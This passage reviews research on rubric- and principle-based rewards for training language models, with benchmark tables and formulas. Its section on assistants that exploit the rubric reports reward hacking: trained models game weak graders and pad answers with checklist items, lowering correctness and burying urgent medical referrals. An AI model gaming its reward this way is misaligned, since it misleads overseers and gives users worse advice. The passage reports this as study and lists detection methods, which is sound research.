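A 50% chance of Yes gives a reward of 0, and a 90% chance gives 2.2. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted verdicts, and the majority agreed with 88.9% of those they checked. The third step makes the labels more reliable, but it can also remove a fault that only one annotator knew enough to notice.

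The team compared this approach with a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences between the same responses. All four rows in the table start from Llama 3.3 70B:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, overall preferences | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or no on helpfulness only | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Many principles, tested with "accuracy of information" throughout | 81.9 | 70.9 |
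| Many principles, tested with one chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The full method beats the Bradley–Terry model by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. With an 8B model, the margin was only 1.1 points on each benchmark, or about four of the 350 questions on JudgeBench. A slower version that reasons before answering, built on Qwen3-32B, reached 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench.

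Part of the larger margin comes from telling the reward model what to look for. On RM-Bench's safety questions, the team used the principle "safety compliance" where the assistant should refuse and "compliance with prompt instructions" where it should help, which tells the model what kind of answer should win. On JudgeBench's reasoning questions it used "ethical compliance", an odd choice that may have been made because it scored well. With accuracy as the only principle, the lead over Bradley–Terry shrinks to 3.4 and 2.0 points. A single yes-or-no verdict on helpfulness does about as well on JudgeBench, so much of the gain there depends on picking a suitable principle for each category.

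Naming a principle did have a benefit on RM-Bench, where it evidently made the reward model less sensitive to style. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the model with many principles chose correctly 80.5% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the Bradley–Terry model. When the right answer had the more elaborate style, the Bradley–Terry model was ahead, 89.2% to 85.5%.

For each pair of responses in PrincipleBench, the team's own test, all three annotators agreed that one satisfies a principle and the other fails it. The model with many principles picked the right response 91.6% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model did so 89.5% of the time without being given the principle, probably because a response that fails on one principle is usually worse in other ways too.

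The team also trained assistants from Qwen3-32B, which scored 44.0 on the second version of Arena Hard. Training with principles raised the score to 55.6, while training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it to 47.5. The difference is large, but the principle-based rewards came from the slower version, which takes about a hundred times as much computation to score an answer and started from a different language model. The team used the fast version to train a different assistant but did not train a Bradley–Terry counterpart, so no experiment isolates the effect of the principles on a trained assistant.

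### One rubric, two ways to score it

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the combination rule. A language model with access to reference answers wrote a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Most rubrics had seven or eight criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For a question about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic, one essential criterion was recommending about 150 units of bicarbonate in the first four hours.

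The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with two kinds of reward. For the first, GPT-4o mini judged each criterion as met or unmet, and a program combined the verdicts:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.8. For the second kind of reward, GPT-4o mini read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. The table shows how the trained models did on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with all scores out of 100:

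| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Four generic criteria, summed | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Rubrics by o3-mini, summed | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Rubrics by o3-mini, one overall rating | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Rubrics by GPT-4o, summed | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Rubrics by GPT-4o, one overall rating | 31.9 | 36.6 |

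Models trained on one overall rating outscored those trained on a weighted sum of separate criterion scores in every comparison. On HealthBench, the margin was 5.5 points with o3-mini's rubrics and about 2 points with GPT-4o's. On GPQA Diamond, the margins were 5.3 and 6.3 points respectively, but those scores varied by up to 5 points between repeated runs. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a grader can balance the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights can.

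This counts against fixed weights, but it doesn't support overall judgements made without criteria. Training on overall ratings made without a rubric or reference answer led to HealthBench scores about 6 to 7 points lower than training on overall ratings made with a rubric. Some of that difference came from the reference answers used to write the rubrics, since a reference answer alone did almost as well. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench prompts, rubrics written without reference answers still raised the score from 23.9 to 32.0, so listing the criteria seems to help by itself. However, HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which favors models trained on them.

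The way the sum handles pitfall criteria may also have put it at an unfair disadvantage. The formula gives points for satisfying a pitfall criterion, on the assumption that it describes good behavior, such as avoiding misinformation. But one pitfall in the bicarbonate example reads "Does not mention the risks" of correcting the acidity too fast. If the program scored this as written, a response would gain points for leaving out the risks. A grader reading the whole rubric could work out what the item meant. Pitfalls make up 13% of the medical criteria, but it is unclear how many have this problem.

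The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers used both kinds of reward. They trained a specialist model for open-ended clinical questions first on one overall rating per answer, from a grader given the rubric, and then on the weighted share of criteria each answer met. The two stages used different rubrics, so they don't show which kind of reward works better. The developers also note that longer answers tend to meet more of HealthBench's criteria, so a higher score there may partly reflect length.

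### Assistants that exploit the rubric

Gunjal and colleagues expected explicit criteria to be harder to exploit than opaque scores, but they did not test this. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did, in a study that Gunjal also worked on. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then regraded the answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the training grader had newly accepted and calculated:

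exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three models reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts, so most of the apparent progress was false by the end. With the stronger grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%. Both graders made similar mistakes, such as marking a two-part criterion as met when the answer met only one part, or giving credit for something the answer only implied.

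*Rubrics as Rewards* used the same weak grader. These errors may have affected its summed rewards more than its overall ratings, and a stronger grader might narrow the gap between the two.

A stronger grader doesn't fix a rubric that leaves things out. When the three leading models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the assistant trained with the stronger grader over the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On 7-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

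Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. They did not test this explanation by changing the rubrics. The result is a warning about long checklists more than about separate scores in general, since separate ratings of correctness and conciseness revealed the damage. All the judges were language models, although their verdicts on individual criteria agreed with experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

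*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the problem to adding the points together, which lets easy points make up for missing a more important item. Suppose a rubric for the warfarin question gives 3 points for warning about bleeding and 1 point each for sympathy, stretching advice, heat, and signs that call for a doctor. Answer A omits the warning but earns the other 4 points, so it outscores Answer B, which gets 3 points for the warning alone.

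The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage is the share of HealthBench's detailed criteria that the answers met. Appropriateness is their score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
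| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on summed criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on summed criteria, answers were four times as long. In one answer, the advice to call the emergency services first appeared after 2,165 characters. The incentive to add material was already visible before training. Adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, without any analysis, raised its reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the answer's most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

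The grouped version sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. Scoring within each group therefore works like product and threshold rules, but the group scores are still added together.

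Cutting the answers by 42% didn't change the appropriateness score, so length alone didn't explain its fall. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss. Giving one overall score for the whole list recovered nearly 40%, about as much as the researchers' full method. This result agrees with *Rubrics as Rewards* and is stronger evidence, because the criteria and the training algorithm stayed the same. But every version remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness, and a language model rather than clinicians applied the physicians' criteria. The problem also wasn't universal, since in writing, two AI graders that saw no rubric almost always preferred the model trained on summed criteria.

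Other researchers are working on ways to detect or limit exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a grader so they can see when an assistant starts exploiting those biases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes any one criterion a less reliable source of points. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

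### Weights that change during training

A criterion's written weight can differ greatly from its influence on training. Most of these rubric experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, which generates several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for an urgent referral and 1 point for advice to drink water. If all eight responses include the referral, it raises every reward equally and has no effect on the advantages. If four of them also mention water, those four have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The advantages would be just as large if the responses had differed only on the 5-point referral. They are also the same if no response includes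 the referral, so training can reinforce the advice about water while the assistant continues to leave out the urgent referral.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the reward. If a grader's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when a response meets one criterion, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it meets another, meeting the first adds four times as much to the reward. Yes-or-no verdicts remove this difference but produce many ties.

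Some methods therefore adjust the weights as training proceeds. *RuACT* (2026) includes one as a point of comparison for its own method. It multiplies each criterion's weight by:

1 + 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of responses in the group that meet the criterion. The multiplier is 1.5 when half of them do and 1 when all or none do, so it emphasises criteria on which the responses differ. It can't help with a referral that no response includes.

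*MetaRubric* (2026) instead gives more weight to the criteria an assistant keeps failing. It sorts criteria into four classes, from nice-to-have points to dangerous errors, and gives the more serious classes higher starting weights. It then raises the weights of the types of criteria that the assistant fails most often in a separate round of grading, within limits meant to preserve the rubric's priorities. The limits matter because an assistant may keep failing a criterion that is badly worded or impossible to meet, and extra weight would then make the reward worse.

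*RARE* (2026) changes the criteria during training, because many stop distinguishing between responses once the assistant has learned to meet them. In an experiment on writing scripts for three types of video, the researchers paused training at the first revision of the rubric for each type. They then continued one copy of the model with the old rubric and another with the revised one, using the same data in the same order. After 20 more steps, the revised rubric had produced better scripts for all three types. The comparison is cleaner than most, but it shows that updating the rubric helps, which could also be true for a grader that gives only one overall score.
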